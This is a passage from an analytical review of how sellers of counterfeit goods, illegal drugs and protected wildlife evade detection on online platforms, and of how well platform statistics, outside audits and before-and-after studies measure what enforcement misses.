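Sellers were using hidden links at least five years before that report. ChannelX (2020) described a lawsuit in which Amazon accused two influencers of posting pairs of photographs on social media, one of the generic product to order and one of the luxury counterfeit the buyer would receive. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sues Alleged Counterfeiters in ‘Hidden Links’ Scheme* covered a later Amazon lawsuit, in which sellers had allegedly blurred the brand's logo in many of their product pictures. Blurring the logo is a weaker disguise than using a generic photograph, because the picture still shows the counterfeit.

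A seller who describes goods in code loses some buyers. A hidden link avoids much of that loss, because the influencer's followers go straight to the right page even if it looks dull. The seller still loses customers who search the marketplace for the brand, and comes to depend on the influencer.

UNICRI recommends AI tools that simulate test purchases and compare the goods delivered with those advertised. This would provide evidence missing from the listing. But someone has to choose which of the thousands of listings for generic bags to test, and a careful seller could send strangers a generic bag instead of the counterfeit.

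### What each tactic defeats

Although the three trades differ, their tactics work against the same few parts of a detection system.

| What the tactic defeats | Tactics that sellers use | What could still reveal the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Word filters | Code words, slang, emoji, altered letters, coded prices, a false material or category | The photographs, or the rest of the text |
| Image matching | Blurred logos, photographs of a generic product | A test purchase |
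| Account history | Several accounts for one business, old accounts put to a new use, groups reopened under similar names | Contact details, names and phrases that the accounts share |
| The platform's field of view | Private messages, short-lived posts, referrals to another platform, hidden links | The other platform's records, or a test purchase |

Disguised wording is the most common tactic in these studies, which is unsurprising because it is easy to do. But words are also the easiest thing for researchers to search for, so their counts probably overstate how common the tactic is relative to others.

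Some drug advertisers also seem to have found a way to fake account history, which should be harder. Among the 13% of advertising accounts that had lasted more than three years, about one in nine had posted ordinary comments before switching to drugs. Zha and colleagues suspect that some of these accounts were hijacked, which would have given the advertisers years of innocent history. Running many accounts leaves traces, however. Zha and colleagues linked advertisers to sellers through the contact details in the comments and found 1,948 separate campaigns, the largest with 87 advertising accounts and 16 seller accounts. In 95% of the campaigns, the advertisers used consistent templates for their comments.

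In the ivory study, 76% of sellers had only one item for sale. Some may have been dealers who spread their stock over several accounts, and others people clearing out a relative's house. In either case, the account's current listings give a classifier very little information.

Sellers' tactics are hardest to counter with a better classifier when they keep the real offer outside the platform's data. A disguised word or a blurred logo is still in that data, so a model with enough labelled examples may learn to recognise it. But if the offer is on another company's site, more training on the listing won't reveal it. Zha and colleagues therefore recommend that video platforms and storefront platforms share information about drug activity, though they acknowledge that this raises privacy and legal problems.

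### Buyers have to recognise the offer

All three kinds of seller need strangers to understand what is for sale. A code that only the seller knows attracts no customers, and if enough buyers know it, an investigator can learn it too. Roberts drew this conclusion from the ivory study, arguing in the University of Kent's *Illegal ivory dealers starting to use similar code words* that market conditions "are forcing traders to standardise on code words".

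In the earlier payoff example, where a sale is worth 100 and a listing costs 12 to post, a disguise that 60% of buyers understand is profitable until the platform catches 80% of such listings. A new code that only 10% of buyers understand would lose the seller an average of 2 per listing, even if the platform never caught one. Sellers would do best to keep using a familiar code long after the platform has learned it, unless many of them can switch together.

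Traders' behaviour in the Indonesian groups is consistent with this. They were using the same type of price code in 2025 as in 2020, even though an Indonesian news outlet had written about it. Newcomers could learn the code by reading a few comment threads, as Smith and colleagues and Postma did. The drug advertisers' slang was so common that a filter built from earlier research caught nearly all their comments.

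Enforcers can exploit convergence by concentrating on a few terms, as Alfino and Roberts recommend for manual searches, and by sharing newly discovered terms between countries. They can also pose as customers, since a seller who serves strangers cannot easily tell which of them are investigators. University researchers have less freedom to do this. Zha and colleagues planned to message sellers to check that the sellers were genuine, but their ethics board refused permission because this might have counted as assisting a crime.

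Many code words are also ordinary words. If enough innocent people use them, they can keep protecting sellers even after everyone involved has learned the code. A buyer who opens ten irrelevant adverts before finding ivory wastes only a few minutes, but a platform that removes ten legitimate antiques for each piece of ivory harms ten honest sellers.

Buyers must be able to recognise an offer, but not necessarily on the platform where they pay. When a seller uses a hidden link, buyers recognise the offer on social media, and the listing itself can be completely uninformative. Regular customers may need no public advert at all. Enforcers who want to find these sellers through recognisable offers have to look wherever strangers first learn about the goods, which for a marketplace usually means another company's site.

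### When disguise is evidence of adaptation

A seller may post a misleading listing without intending to disguise anything. Mongabay (2026), a news organisation that worked with Bellingcat on the Indonesian investigation, visited a pet shop near Jakarta that had advertised a Javan coucal, a protected bird, on a marketplace. The manager said he had not known that the species was protected. He had an incentive to say so, but the conservation official responsible for inspecting the shop could not identify a coucal chick from a photograph and had to ask a bird breeder.

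The same shop had filed many of its 71 listings on Tokopedia, an Indonesian marketplace, under categories such as books and toys. The manager also said that Tokopedia had suspended his account for selling squirrels, which gave him a reason to hide animals from the site. But the misfiling can only have been a response to the suspension if it began afterwards.

Slang is ambiguous for a different reason. Zha and colleagues treat it as an evasion technique, but drug slang is much older than automated detection, and a seller may use it because customers do. Replacing letters with lookalike characters is much better evidence of intent to evade detection, since it makes a comment harder to read and has little other purpose. A generic listing is also hard to explain innocently when the buyer receives a counterfeit.

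The clearest evidence that the codes were meant to evade enforcement comes from one of the Facebook groups that Postma found. Its description told members to "prioritise using codes so the group stays safe from being banned". It is unclear whether the codes helped. When Bellingcat asked Meta whether its moderation systems could recognise the price codes, Meta replied that "bad actors constantly evolve their tactics" and did not answer the question. The groups may have lasted for years because the codes worked, or because Facebook was not looking for coded prices.

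Even intentional disguise can become more common without any seller changing tactics. Suppose 1,000 sellers each post one listing, and half of them have always used coded wording. The platform removes 90% of the 500 plain listings and 30% of the 500 coded ones, leaving 50 plain and 350 coded. A researcher who searches the next day will find that about 88% of the listings are coded and may wrongly conclude that sellers have adapted. A single search cannot distinguish this selection effect from a deliberate change of wording.

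The difference matters for predicting which disguises will appear next, though it might not matter to a platform on that day, since it faces the same 350 coded listings either way. If sellers are experimenting, the platform should expect new disguises, whereas filtering alone would leave only those already in use.

The ivory search has this problem because it was done only once, eight years after eBay's ban, with no earlier count of the same words for comparison. Claims about counterfeits rest on a plausible order of events. IPIC, Canada's institute for intellectual property professionals, states that marketplaces' detection technology led hidden links to proliferate, and UNICRI describes criminals refining their methods as safeguards improved. This is believable because hidden links would have little point if marketplaces did not check listings. But influencer marketing also grew over those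 years and would have made hidden links more profitable in any case. To separate the two causes, someone would need to count hidden links before and after a marketplace improved its detection, and ideally compare the change with that at a similar marketplace that had not.

The Indonesian Facebook studies come closest to a repeated observation, and they show little change in the sellers' code over about five years. That suggests that Facebook was putting little pressure on this tactic, or that traders had too much to lose by abandoning a code their buyers knew. The groups were less stable. Of the 38 that Smith and colleagues had studied, 23 no longer existed by July 2022. Five groups that closed during the study reopened under similar names. Because the closure came first in each case, this is better evidence of a response than any of the coded adverts, although the members only moved to a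 new group and did not need a new disguise.

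## Platform figures and outside audits of what is missed

Reading listings shows how sellers disguise illegal goods, but not how often the disguises get past a platform. Measuring that requires knowing how many illegal listings the platform stops and how many it misses. Platforms publish large figures for what they stop, and outside researchers try to count what remains, but hardly anyone has both numbers for the same goods on the same site.

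### What platforms count

Companies in an industry coalition blocked 63.3 million prohibited wildlife listings and suspected sellers between 2018 and the end of 2025, according to the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online's *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild*. In 2024, after about six years, they had reported a total of 24.1 million. The total grew by another 39.2 million in less than two years.

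Illegal trade is very unlikely to have grown that fast. The coalition, which has 41 member companies, plausibly credits the jump largely to new AI detection at firms such as Alibaba and Meta. Record-keeping has also changed, since many members kept no separate figures for wildlife when the coalition began.

The total is a poor measure of success. It counts listings and sellers together, and the coalition does not break it down by company or estimate how many of the blocked listings were illegal. Simone Haysom, who directs GI-TOC's work on environmental crime, told Mongabay, "You don't know what's been removed by who."

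Figures for single tools are smaller and easier to interpret. The Chinese technology company Baidu and the International Fund for Animal Welfare run an image recogniser that covers 34 species and products. It screened 430,000 suspicious images, correctly identified 40,000 that showed its targets, and led to the removal of 15,000 postings. Because the images had already been marked as suspicious, these figures leave out pictures that nobody suspected.

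The coalition also trains volunteers to look for what the software misses. The volunteers have found tens of thousands of suspicious listings and hundreds of new evasion tactics and search terms. These findings show that the software misses some listings, but they don't give a miss rate, because the coalition does not report how many listings the volunteers looked through or how many of the suspicious ones turned out to be illegal.

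### Amazon's 99.9%

Amazon publishes a percentage, which sounds more like a detection rate. Its controls blocked 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before brand owners had to report them, according to Manchester (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, citing Amazon's 2026 *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report*. Amazon's figure for 2024 was "more than 99%". An older Amazon report (2023) describes the percentage more clearly as a share of "blocked or removed listings".

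Amazon's percentage, like Meta's, excludes listings nobody suspects from both the numerator and the denominator. If Amazon blocks 999 listings for fake handbags and a brand reports one more, the published rate is 99.9%, whether or not another 5,000 fakes are on sale unnoticed. The false negative rate is 0.1% without those 5,000 and about 83% with them.

Persistent sellers raise the published rate. If 100 sellers each resubmit a listing until it gets through, on a site that catches nine attempts in ten, the site blocks 900 attempts on average, and all 100 sellers end up with a fake on sale. If brands report ten of those fakes, the site can truthfully state that it stopped 98.9% of suspected listings before any brand had to act.

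Amazon does seem to count attempts. In its first report of this kind, the company said it blocked 10 billion suspected counterfeit listings in 2020 (*Amazon says it blocked 10 billion suspected counterfeit listings*, The Jordan Times). That is more than one listing for every person alive, so most were probably automated or repeated submissions. Amazon seized about two million counterfeit products in the same year.

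A better sign of progress is that brands are complaining less. Amazon says that valid notices of infringement from brands fell by about 35% between 2020 and 2024, even though the number of products on sale grew. The number of listing attempts it blocked rose by more than 250% over the same period, and Amazon credits this for the fall in notices. Brands search for fakes independently, so their notices are a partial check on Amazon's software, but brands can report only what they recognise. Notices fall when sellers give up, but also when sellers switch to hidden links or brands search less.

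### Prevalence

Facebook calls this kind of percentage the proactive rate. The rate for hate speech had passed 97% when Facebook (2021) warned that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company prefers prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, which it estimates from random samples.

In the earlier example of a marketplace with 1,000 illegal listings among a million, measuring prevalence would have revealed the sellers' success. Prevalence would have risen from 0.005% to 0.04% as they adapted, assuming every listing got the same number of views and reviewers removed only illegal listings.

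Prevalence depends on how much forbidden content people try to post as well as how much detection misses, so it is not a false negative rate. Meta cites both factors in explaining its latest figures. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose over the same period from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events.

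No such figure exists for wildlife on Facebook. The restricted goods section of Meta's enforcement report covers only drugs and firearms and expressly excludes animals and their parts. An independent compilation of the company's data, *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, lists about 16 policy areas, five of which have prevalence figures.

Even a difference between two proactive rates is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence of each kind of content. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook acted on about 900,000 pieces of drug-sale content, of which it had detected 83.3% itself. For firearm sales, the figures were 670,000 and 69.9%. Its software may have been worse at recognising firearm sales, or users may have been quicker to report them.

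Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This could make much larger samples affordable, which would help most with rare violations such as wildlife sales. But if the model that labels the sample has the same weaknesses as the model that enforces the rules, both could miss a new disguise, and measured prevalence would not rise.

### Ivory carvings on eBay, a month later

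Outsiders can rarely draw a random sample of what a platform's users see, so they usually search for violations themselves and check later which are still there. Researchers did this on eBay's British site in 2018, in the netsuke study that Miller reported on. Because sellers often name the wrong material, the researchers searched for the object rather than the material. They recorded 3,214 netsuke on 17 March and looked for the Schreger lines of elephant ivory in the photographs. They classed 72 as likely elephant ivory and another 72 as suspected or possible.

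A month later, 38 of the 72 likely ivory pieces had sold, and only one listing had been taken down before its sale ended. Eight other netsuke listings had disappeared before the researchers could study their pictures. The researchers concluded that eBay had removed between 1.3% and 6.9% of the ivory. If all eight missing listings were likely ivory, the share removed would be 9 out of 80, or 11.3%. Even that figure may overstate eBay's removals, because the researchers could not tell whether eBay or the seller had taken a listing down.

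Identifying ivory from photographs is difficult. Two graders examined the same 100 items and at first agreed on only 11 of the 17 found to be elephant ivory. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 14. Grading mistakes could change the count of 72 considerably, but they would not raise the removal rate from a few per cent to a high one.

Disguise explains only part of eBay's failure. Many sellers had described their ivory as bone, which a word filter could not catch. But four listings stayed up for the whole month even though the seller had entered a material such as ivory, tusk, walrus or whale in the field for the item's main material.

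The removal rate covers only listings that were on the site when the researchers looked. It excludes listings that eBay had blocked at posting or removed before 17 March, and only eBay could have supplied that number. If eBay had already stopped 700 ivory netsuke, its overall miss rate would have been about 9%, and if it had stopped none, about 99%. The researchers would have seen the same 72 carvings in either case.

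### Illicit posts on Twitter

The largest audit of this kind covered Twitter, now X. For *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a program that searched for known hashtags and accounts, used a language model to pick out illicit promotions, and took new search terms from what it found. Between November 2022 and April 2023 it scanned over 53 million posts and identified 12.4 million illicit ones from about 580,000 accounts. About 70% of the illicit posts advertised pornography or sexual services, 13% gambling and 8% illegal drugs.

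Wang and colleagues then rechecked samples of these posts four times between 10 April and 1 May 2023. The results for five of their eight weekly groups follow.

| Week of posting | Approximate age at last check | Online at first check | Online at last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 October 2022 | 6 months | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| 5–11 December 2022 | 4½ to 5 months | 57.8% | 55.9% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 4½ months | 76.2% | 71.3% |
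| 16–22 January 2023 | 3 to 3½ months | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| 6–12 March 2023 | 7 weeks | 94.7% | 93.0% |

They summarise this as over 90% of posts surviving the first two months and almost 80% being gone after six. The table doesn't fit well with the slow but fairly thorough clean-up this suggests, in which older posts are less likely to have survived. The January posts were older than the March posts, yet more of them survived. The October posts had also almost stopped disappearing, with about 1% of those remaining lost during the three weeks of checks. At that pace, only about a tenth would have been lost in six months.

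It seems more likely that Twitter removed most of the October posts in one or more bursts before April. Elon Musk bought the company in the week those posts appeared and soon cut its staff heavily, so the October and January posts were moderated differently. Because Wang and colleagues checked all the posts in the same three weeks, their data cannot separate the effect of a post's age from that of its posting date. The table doesn't show whether most of the January posts were gone by July.

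Very short-lived posts are probably missing as well. The program could not find posts that Twitter removed within minutes, so the survival rates cover only posts that lasted long enough to be collected.

### Accounts that post little

Wang and colleagues compared short-lived with long-lived posts by category, wording, writing style and type of account, and found only one significant difference. The accounts behind the short-lived posts averaged 379 illicit posts in the dataset, and those behind the long-lived posts averaged 62. The comparison gives little support to their suggestion that posts survived because of the sellers' evasion tactics, such as slang and messages hidden in pictures or usernames.

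A check of about 154,000 accounts showed the same pattern. The 79% still available in mid-April had an average of three illicit posts, while the suspended accounts had an average of 87. Accounts that survive have more time to post, so time alone would have given them the higher average.

Twitter's way of removing posts could explain this. About 92% of the posts that disappeared did so because Twitter had suspended the whole account. Suppose each illicit post has the same small chance, *q*, of getting its account suspended. An account with *n* posts then survives with probability

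(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at 0.5%, an account with three illicit posts has a 98.5% chance of surviving, one with 62 has a 73% chance, and one with 379 has a 15% chance, even though all three are equally well disguised. Selection would therefore favor accounts that post little, whether or not their owners had thought about detection.

Some accounts were far from the averages. Over 93% had fewer than ten illicit posts, while the busiest 0.17% produced a third of the total. One account offering leaked data, registered in 2020, had published more than 198,000 illicit posts without a ban. The comparison includes only posts that the researchers' own classifier recognised, so the study could not have shown any benefit, even a large one, from a disguise that fooled that classifier.

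Wang and colleagues also estimated how common illicit posts were on Twitter as a whole, using an archived 1% sample of all posts. They ran their classifier on one day's sample from each of six months in 2023 and found that between 2.7% and 4.8% of posts were illicit promotions. Drugs made up 8% of the posts their program had found by searching. If drugs made up the same share of the illicit promotions in the sample, drug adverts were roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of all posts. This estimate counts posts, whereas Facebook's prevalence counts views, but it is a rare case of outsiders estimating a base rate without relying on search terms.

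### Wildlife adverts on 61 platforms

Wildlife researchers have no such archive. *Wildlife Has a Facebook Problem* (Gray and Haysom, 2026) draws on a monitoring programme run by GI-TOC and its partners, whose local teams covered ten countries. Each team listed threatened or protected species that sellers in its region were known to offer online, then scanned a wide range of platforms and selected those where it found relevant adverts. Team members searched these platforms using common names, misspellings and code words, saved screenshots of suspected adverts and sent them to a data manager to check.

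Between April 2024 and March 2026, the teams recorded 21,904 adverts on 61 platforms. Facebook had 16,290 of them, or 74%, and WhatsApp came next with 5%.

Gray and Haysom designed the searches to give each platform comparable effort, but the teams found 12,782 of the Facebook adverts (78%) while browsing groups or looking at Facebook's recommendations. Only 3,508 came from active searches. If all 5,614 adverts on other platforms had come from searches, Facebook's share of search results would be 38%. That is a minimum, since some of those adverts must also have turned up without a search. Facebook is still far ahead of every other platform on this measure, but its three-quarters share of all the adverts partly reflects how easy it is to keep finding them there once researchers have started looking.

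Wang and colleagues found something similar when they searched other platforms by hand using 200 of their Twitter search terms. They found at least one illicit promotion for 83% of the terms on Facebook, 52% on TikTok and 35% on YouTube. One post was enough to count as a hit, so these figures don't measure the volume of promotions.

Facebook's recommendations help researchers as well as buyers find wildlife adverts. *For sale on Facebook* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after an AFP journalist looked at a handful of accounts selling wildlife, posts offering animal parts began to appear routinely in the journalist's feed. Facebook's systems can therefore already group such posts to some extent. But a recommendation system can do this just by tracking who looks at which posts, and people who look at protected parrots probably look at legal ones too. Moderators could use the groupings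 to decide where to look, but not to determine which adverts are illegal.

Many of the adverts were also undisguised, and some stayed up after people had reported them. Gray and Haysom describe a test by the campaign group Avaaz, whose researchers used Facebook's search bar and in 48 hours found 129 posts offering endangered species. Facebook removed 13% of these without a report from the researchers. They reported the rest, and a week later only 43% of those had come down. Gray and Haysom also reported a group called "Pangolins & scales", and Facebook rejected the report.

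When a post stays up after a person reports it, the classifier cannot be the only thing at fault. The report may have gone to an automated system that made the same mistake, or to a reviewer who did not know the species or the language. Only 12% of the adverts in the study were in English, and Gray and Haysom argue that Facebook moderates other languages poorly. The company may also have given the reports little priority. A low removal rate therefore reflects the whole enforcement process and is not by itself evidence that sellers have evaded a classifier.

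Meta did not answer Mongabay's questions about the study. It also declined to respond to AFP, pointing to its policies restricting the sale of endangered species. Gray told AFP in June 2026 that even the accounts and groups named in the April report were still active.

### Estimating how many sellers nobody found

Searches like these give only a minimum count. Ecologists have the same problem counting animals that hide, and one way they estimate the total is mark-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then fish again and see how many of the second catch have marks. For online sellers, a username can serve as the mark.

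Suppose one sweep of a marketplace finds 100 ivory sellers, and a second sweep a week later finds 80, of whom 20 were also in the first. A quarter of the second group had been seen before, which suggests that the first sweep found a quarter of all the sellers. The total would then be about 400. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*,

where *N* is the estimated number of sellers, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers found in each sweep and *m* is the number found in both. The two sweeps found 160 different sellers between them, so the method implies that another 240 were never seen.

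This works only if all sellers are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 800 sellers, of whom 80 are conspicuous and 720 are careful. The first sweep finds half of the conspicuous sellers (40) and one in 12 of the careful ones (60). The second finds 40% of the conspicuous sellers (32) and one in 15 of the careful ones (48). On average, 16 conspicuous and four careful sellers turn up in both. The researcher again counts 100 sellers in the first sweep, 80 in the second and 20 in both, and so again estimates 400, half the true number. The estimate is too low because conspicuous sellers are more likely to turn up in both sweeps.

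The opposite error happens when sellers change their names. If ten of the 20 repeat sellers had opened new accounts between the sweeps, the researcher would count only ten matches and estimate 800 sellers instead of 400. Enforcement makes this more likely, because suspended sellers often come back under another name.

Yeo, McCrea and Roberts (2017), in *A novel application of mark-recapture to examine behaviour*, tried the method on ivory sellers on eBay's British site. They searched for antique ivory at the same time every Friday for eight weeks in 2014. Two former law enforcement experts then spent about eight hours on each week's results, enough time to examine roughly two-thirds of them, and identified 42 to 67 elephant ivory items a week.

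Yeo and colleagues used a version of the method that lets sellers arrive and leave during the study and allows for some being harder to find than others. In the best-fitting model, about 9% of sellers had a 54% chance of appearing in any one sweep, and the rest had a 2% chance. A seller who stayed for all eight weeks would almost certainly have appeared at least once if they were in the first group, but would have had about a 15% chance if they were in the second.

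The estimated total was 710 sellers, with a standard error of 1,125. Yeo and colleagues say this estimate is too imprecise to support any conclusion. When most sellers have a 2% chance of being found, very few are found twice, and the calculation depends almost entirely on those few. The evidence that some sellers were much easier to find than others is considerably stronger than the evidence for how many of each kind there were.

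Sellers with more items on sale were easier to find. Among sellers whom the experts had seen at least once, the fitted model implies that the chance of being found in a given week was about 34% for someone averaging one item and 67% for someone averaging three. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the easily found sellers were dealers and the others were mostly occasional ivory sellers. That is a reasonable guess, but a dealer who split his stock between 20 accounts would look the same as 20 occasional sellers.

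Because the search used the word "ivory", it could not find sellers whose listings called the material bone, however long the study lasted. Mark-recapture can correct for sellers who are hard to find, but not for sellers the search cannot reach. The netsuke researchers avoided this problem by searching for the object instead of the material, but they learned nothing about ivory in other forms.

An audit that records what share of its finds the platform removes is a kind of mark-recapture with the platform as the second searcher, so it shares that method's weakness. On Twitter, the accounts that posted most were the most likely to be suspended, and on eBay, the sellers with the most to sell were the easiest for researchers to find. If platforms and auditors both tend to notice busy sellers, low-volume sellers will be missing from both counts, and the removal rate among an auditor's finds will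 be higher than the rate among all illegal listings.

### Whether block counts and persistent listings conflict

A coalition has blocked 63 million listings and sellers, and researchers can still find pangolins for sale within minutes. Both can be true because blocking more listings does not necessarily leave fewer online. Suppose sellers post 1,000 illegal listings in one year and the platform catches 60%, so it blocks 600 and misses 400. The next year they post 4,000, many of them repeat attempts, and the platform catches 90%. It now blocks 3,600, six times as many, but still leaves 400 for researchers to find.

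The platform would also have blocked 3,600 listings if its catch rate had stayed at 60% and sellers had made 6,000 attempts, but 2,400 illegal listings would then be online. The block count is the same whether detection has improved greatly or not at all, but an audit repeated with the same effort each year would probably show the difference between 400 and 2,400. GI-TOC's monitoring may eventually provide such a series of audits for wildlife, if its teams keep their search methods steady while sellers' vocabulary changes.

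Dividing the 21,904 adverts in Gray and Haysom's study by the coalition's 63.3 million blocks gives 0.03%, but this does not show what share of illegal listings gets through. A few teams working by hand in ten countries found the adverts, and more researchers would have found more. The blocks came from software at dozens of companies over more than seven years.

Brands' complaints fell while Amazon's catalogue grew, so Amazon is probably stopping a larger share of ordinary counterfeits than it did in 2020. Its figures are much weaker evidence about hidden links. For wildlife on Facebook, the outside evidence deserves more weight than the coalition's total. Researchers keep finding plainly worded adverts in public groups, and some stay up after being reported. AI may have greatly increased the number of blocks without affecting that part of the market.

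Persistent listings are therefore weak evidence that sellers have adapted, because a seller who can openly advertise a dead pangolin does not need to disguise the listing. The Twitter and eBay results suggest that posting little also protects sellers, including those who have never tried to evade detection.

Meta holds most of the records that could show how many illegal wildlife sales Facebook misses. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement could reshape Facebook's wildlife market* (Gray, 2026) lists what outsiders lack, including rejected user reports of wildlife crime and the company's decisions about repeat sellers and groups. The rejected reports would be especially useful, because experts could relabel a sample and estimate how many real violations Meta had seen and left up. To estimate how many violations nobody reported, they would also need a random sample of unreported posts. The settlement,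 which ended a child safety case, requires independent audits of Meta's protections for young users, but not of how it handles wildlife sales.

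## Before-and-after studies of enforcement actions

An audit can show that illegal listings survive, but not whether enforcement changed sellers' behavior. To learn that, researchers have to watch the same sellers before and after enforcement. The best such studies cover counterfeit shops, online pharmacies and fake accounts, and most are more than ten years old. Many of the sellers ran their own websites, so the enforcers include search engines, domain registries, brand owners and banks.

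### From a search result to a counterfeit shop

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) followed websites selling counterfeit luxury goods for eight months from November 2013. (This Wang did not work on the Twitter audit.) The trade was very profitable. A counterfeit of a $2,400 handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make.

Customers found the shops through Google. An organised group, which the study calls a campaign, set up "doorway" pages, many of them on websites it had hacked. A doorway showed Google's indexing software a page full of popular search terms, so it ranked highly, but showed shoppers a shop selling counterfeits. The study calls a search result that leads to a doorway "poisoned". The campaign could point its doorways at a different shop at any time.

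Every day the researchers searched Google for 100 terms for each of 16 brands or product types and examined the top 100 results of each search. They found 2.77 million poisoned results, which led through about 27,000 doorway sites to 7,484 shops. They traced 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns, but could link only 11% of the shops to a campaign.

The researchers started 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and used the order numbers to estimate sales. If a shop numbered one test order 500 and another a week later 570, at most 69 customers ordered in between. This is an upper limit because some of those customers will have left without paying, but it is good enough to show whether sales rose or fell.

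### Warning labels and lost visibility

Google could push a doorway down its rankings or add a warning that the site might be hacked. The warnings appeared on only 2.5% of poisoned results, partly because Google labelled only a site's home page, while the campaigns often used deeper pages. Labelling every poisoned page on the same sites would have raised coverage to just 3.7%.

The labels were also late. For the 694 doorways whose labelling the researchers could date, the average delay was between 13 and 32 days, a range because they did not see every doorway every day. A campaign's busiest period lasted 51 days on average, so a doorway that opened at the start would have gone unlabelled for between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of it. Shoppers could also ignore the labels.

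Orders fell when a campaign lost visibility in search results. The clearest case was KEY, a campaign with 1,980 doorways and 97 shops. In December 2013, most of its results dropped out of Google's top 100, and Google labelled half of those that remained. New orders slowed soon afterwards.

Wang, Der and colleagues could see the rankings but could not tell what had caused the drop. Google might have demoted the doorways, the labels might have put shoppers off, or KEY might have stopped promoting its pages. KEY's shops also stopped processing orders after the drop, so the business may already have been failing. If its operators had lost their bank, for example, they would have had little reason to keep paying for promotion.

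Demotion may also have to push search results far below the top ten to reduce orders. For most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

### Seized shops and their replacements

Brand owners used the courts instead. Two firms acting for them seized nearly 40,000 domain names between February 2012 and July 2014, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study, or 3.9%.

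| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Shops seized | 214 | 76 |
| Average time trading before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Shops replaced | 130 (61%) | 57 (75%) |
| Average time to replacement | Within 7 days | Within 15 days |
| Replacements later seized | 59 | 22 |

A shop that trades for nine weeks and then takes a week to reopen is open 90% of the time. The replacement figures are probably also too low, because the researchers recognised a replacement only when the old doorways led to it. They would have counted a seller who started again with new doorways as gone.

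In February 2014 a brand owner seized one campaign's British shop for counterfeit Abercrombie clothes. Orders there fell at once, while orders at three of the campaign's other shops held steady. Those three shops serve as a rough control group, which is unusual in this research, and make it likely that the seizure caused the fall. But the campaign pointed its doorways at a new domain within 24 hours, and orders never stopped completely.

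Some sellers may have changed domains before anyone acted against them. A shop selling counterfeit Chanel goods changed its domain at the end of June 2014. When the old domain was seized on 11 July, the doorways were already sending shoppers to the new one. Wang, Der and colleagues suggest the change might have been a precaution, though they had no proof. If it was, comparing orders before and after 11 July would show no effect, even though the threat of seizure had changed what the seller did.

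A new domain costs the seller a few dollars, and the legal process to seize one can cost 50 to 100 times as much. The seller can also register a domain in minutes and get it ranking on Google within a day, while a brand owner has to find the shop, file a claim and wait days or weeks for a judge. The firms reduced the cost per domain by seizing hundreds at a time, but most brands then went months between rounds of seizures, which gave each shop longer to trade.

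Wadleigh, Drew and Moore (2015), in *The E-Commerce Market for "Lemons"*, saw similar turnover when they tracked search results for 25 brands in the summer of 2014. Each week, about 32 counterfeit sites per brand appeared in the results and about 32 dropped out. Many of the new sites were copies of old ones. Brands that often filed copyright takedown requests had 8.6 percentage points fewer counterfeit sites in their results, after allowing for differences such as the price of the fakes. The requests may not have caused this difference, because brands that file many of them probably also protect themselves in other ways.

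### A Dutch detector that stopped finding shops

Wang, Der and colleagues saw sellers replace what enforcers removed. SIDN, the registry for Dutch web addresses ending in .nl, has evidence that sellers also changed the features its detector relied on. *Counterfighting Counterfeit* (Wabeke, Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes BrandCounter, a simple detector SIDN built to flag web pages whose titles contained at least five brand names and discount words in total.

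BrandCounter flagged 18,952 sites between August 2017 and March 2019. In the first half of 2018, SIDN reported 4,107 of them to the registrar (a company that sells domain names) with the most flagged sites. The registrar suspended 3,708 of those reported, or 90%. The number of flagged sites then fell sharply.

To find out whether the sellers had given up or had learned to avoid detection, SIDN built another detector, FaDe. It ignores the title and uses nine other features, such as the time of registration, the hosting company and the owner's email provider. In January 2019, FaDe flagged 1,407 sites, and a credit card company's analysts confirmed that 894 were fraudulent shops. BrandCounter would have missed all 894, because it found no matching words in 707 of the titles and at most three in the others. The fall in BrandCounter's count therefore greatly overstated SIDN's success.

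Wabeke and colleagues concluded that the sellers had adapted by replacing brand names with generic product descriptions. This surprised them, because they had not told anyone how BrandCounter worked. Selection pressure is another possible explanation, since the shops FaDe examined could have belonged to sellers who had always used plain titles. These were not just old shops that had survived, because all were registered within the previous year, nearly all of them after the takedowns began. Running FaDe on data from 2017 would have helped to distinguish adaptation from selection, but Wabeke and colleagues report no such test.

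The sellers FaDe found also used different registrars, email providers and hosting companies. The registrar that had suspended thousands of sites was no longer the most popular. This looks like displacement, but the evidence is weaker than the change in titles because FaDe uses the registrar and email provider as clues. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the detector works.

After SIDN and the card company reported the 894 shops, 747 of them (84%) went offline within about three months. Replacing them would have been cheap, since a .nl domain cost less than €10. For the price of a registration, sellers could also get an expired domain with a long history. About 80% of the sites that BrandCounter flagged used expired domains, many of which had belonged to small businesses such as bakeries.

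### Fake Twitter accounts after a crackdown

Some merchants register accounts in bulk and sell them to spammers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of four cents. They used these accounts to train a classifier to recognise how each merchant registered accounts, then ran it on a year of registrations. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts.

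The researchers immediately bought another 14,067 accounts, and Twitter had suspended 90% of them by the time they arrived. "All of the stock got suspended", one merchant said. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more, and 54% of those were suspended on arrival.

Listed prices barely changed, but a spammer cares about the price of an account that works. If accounts sold for four cents each, with no refunds or replacements, a working one would have cost about 40 cents just after the crackdown and about nine cents two weeks later.

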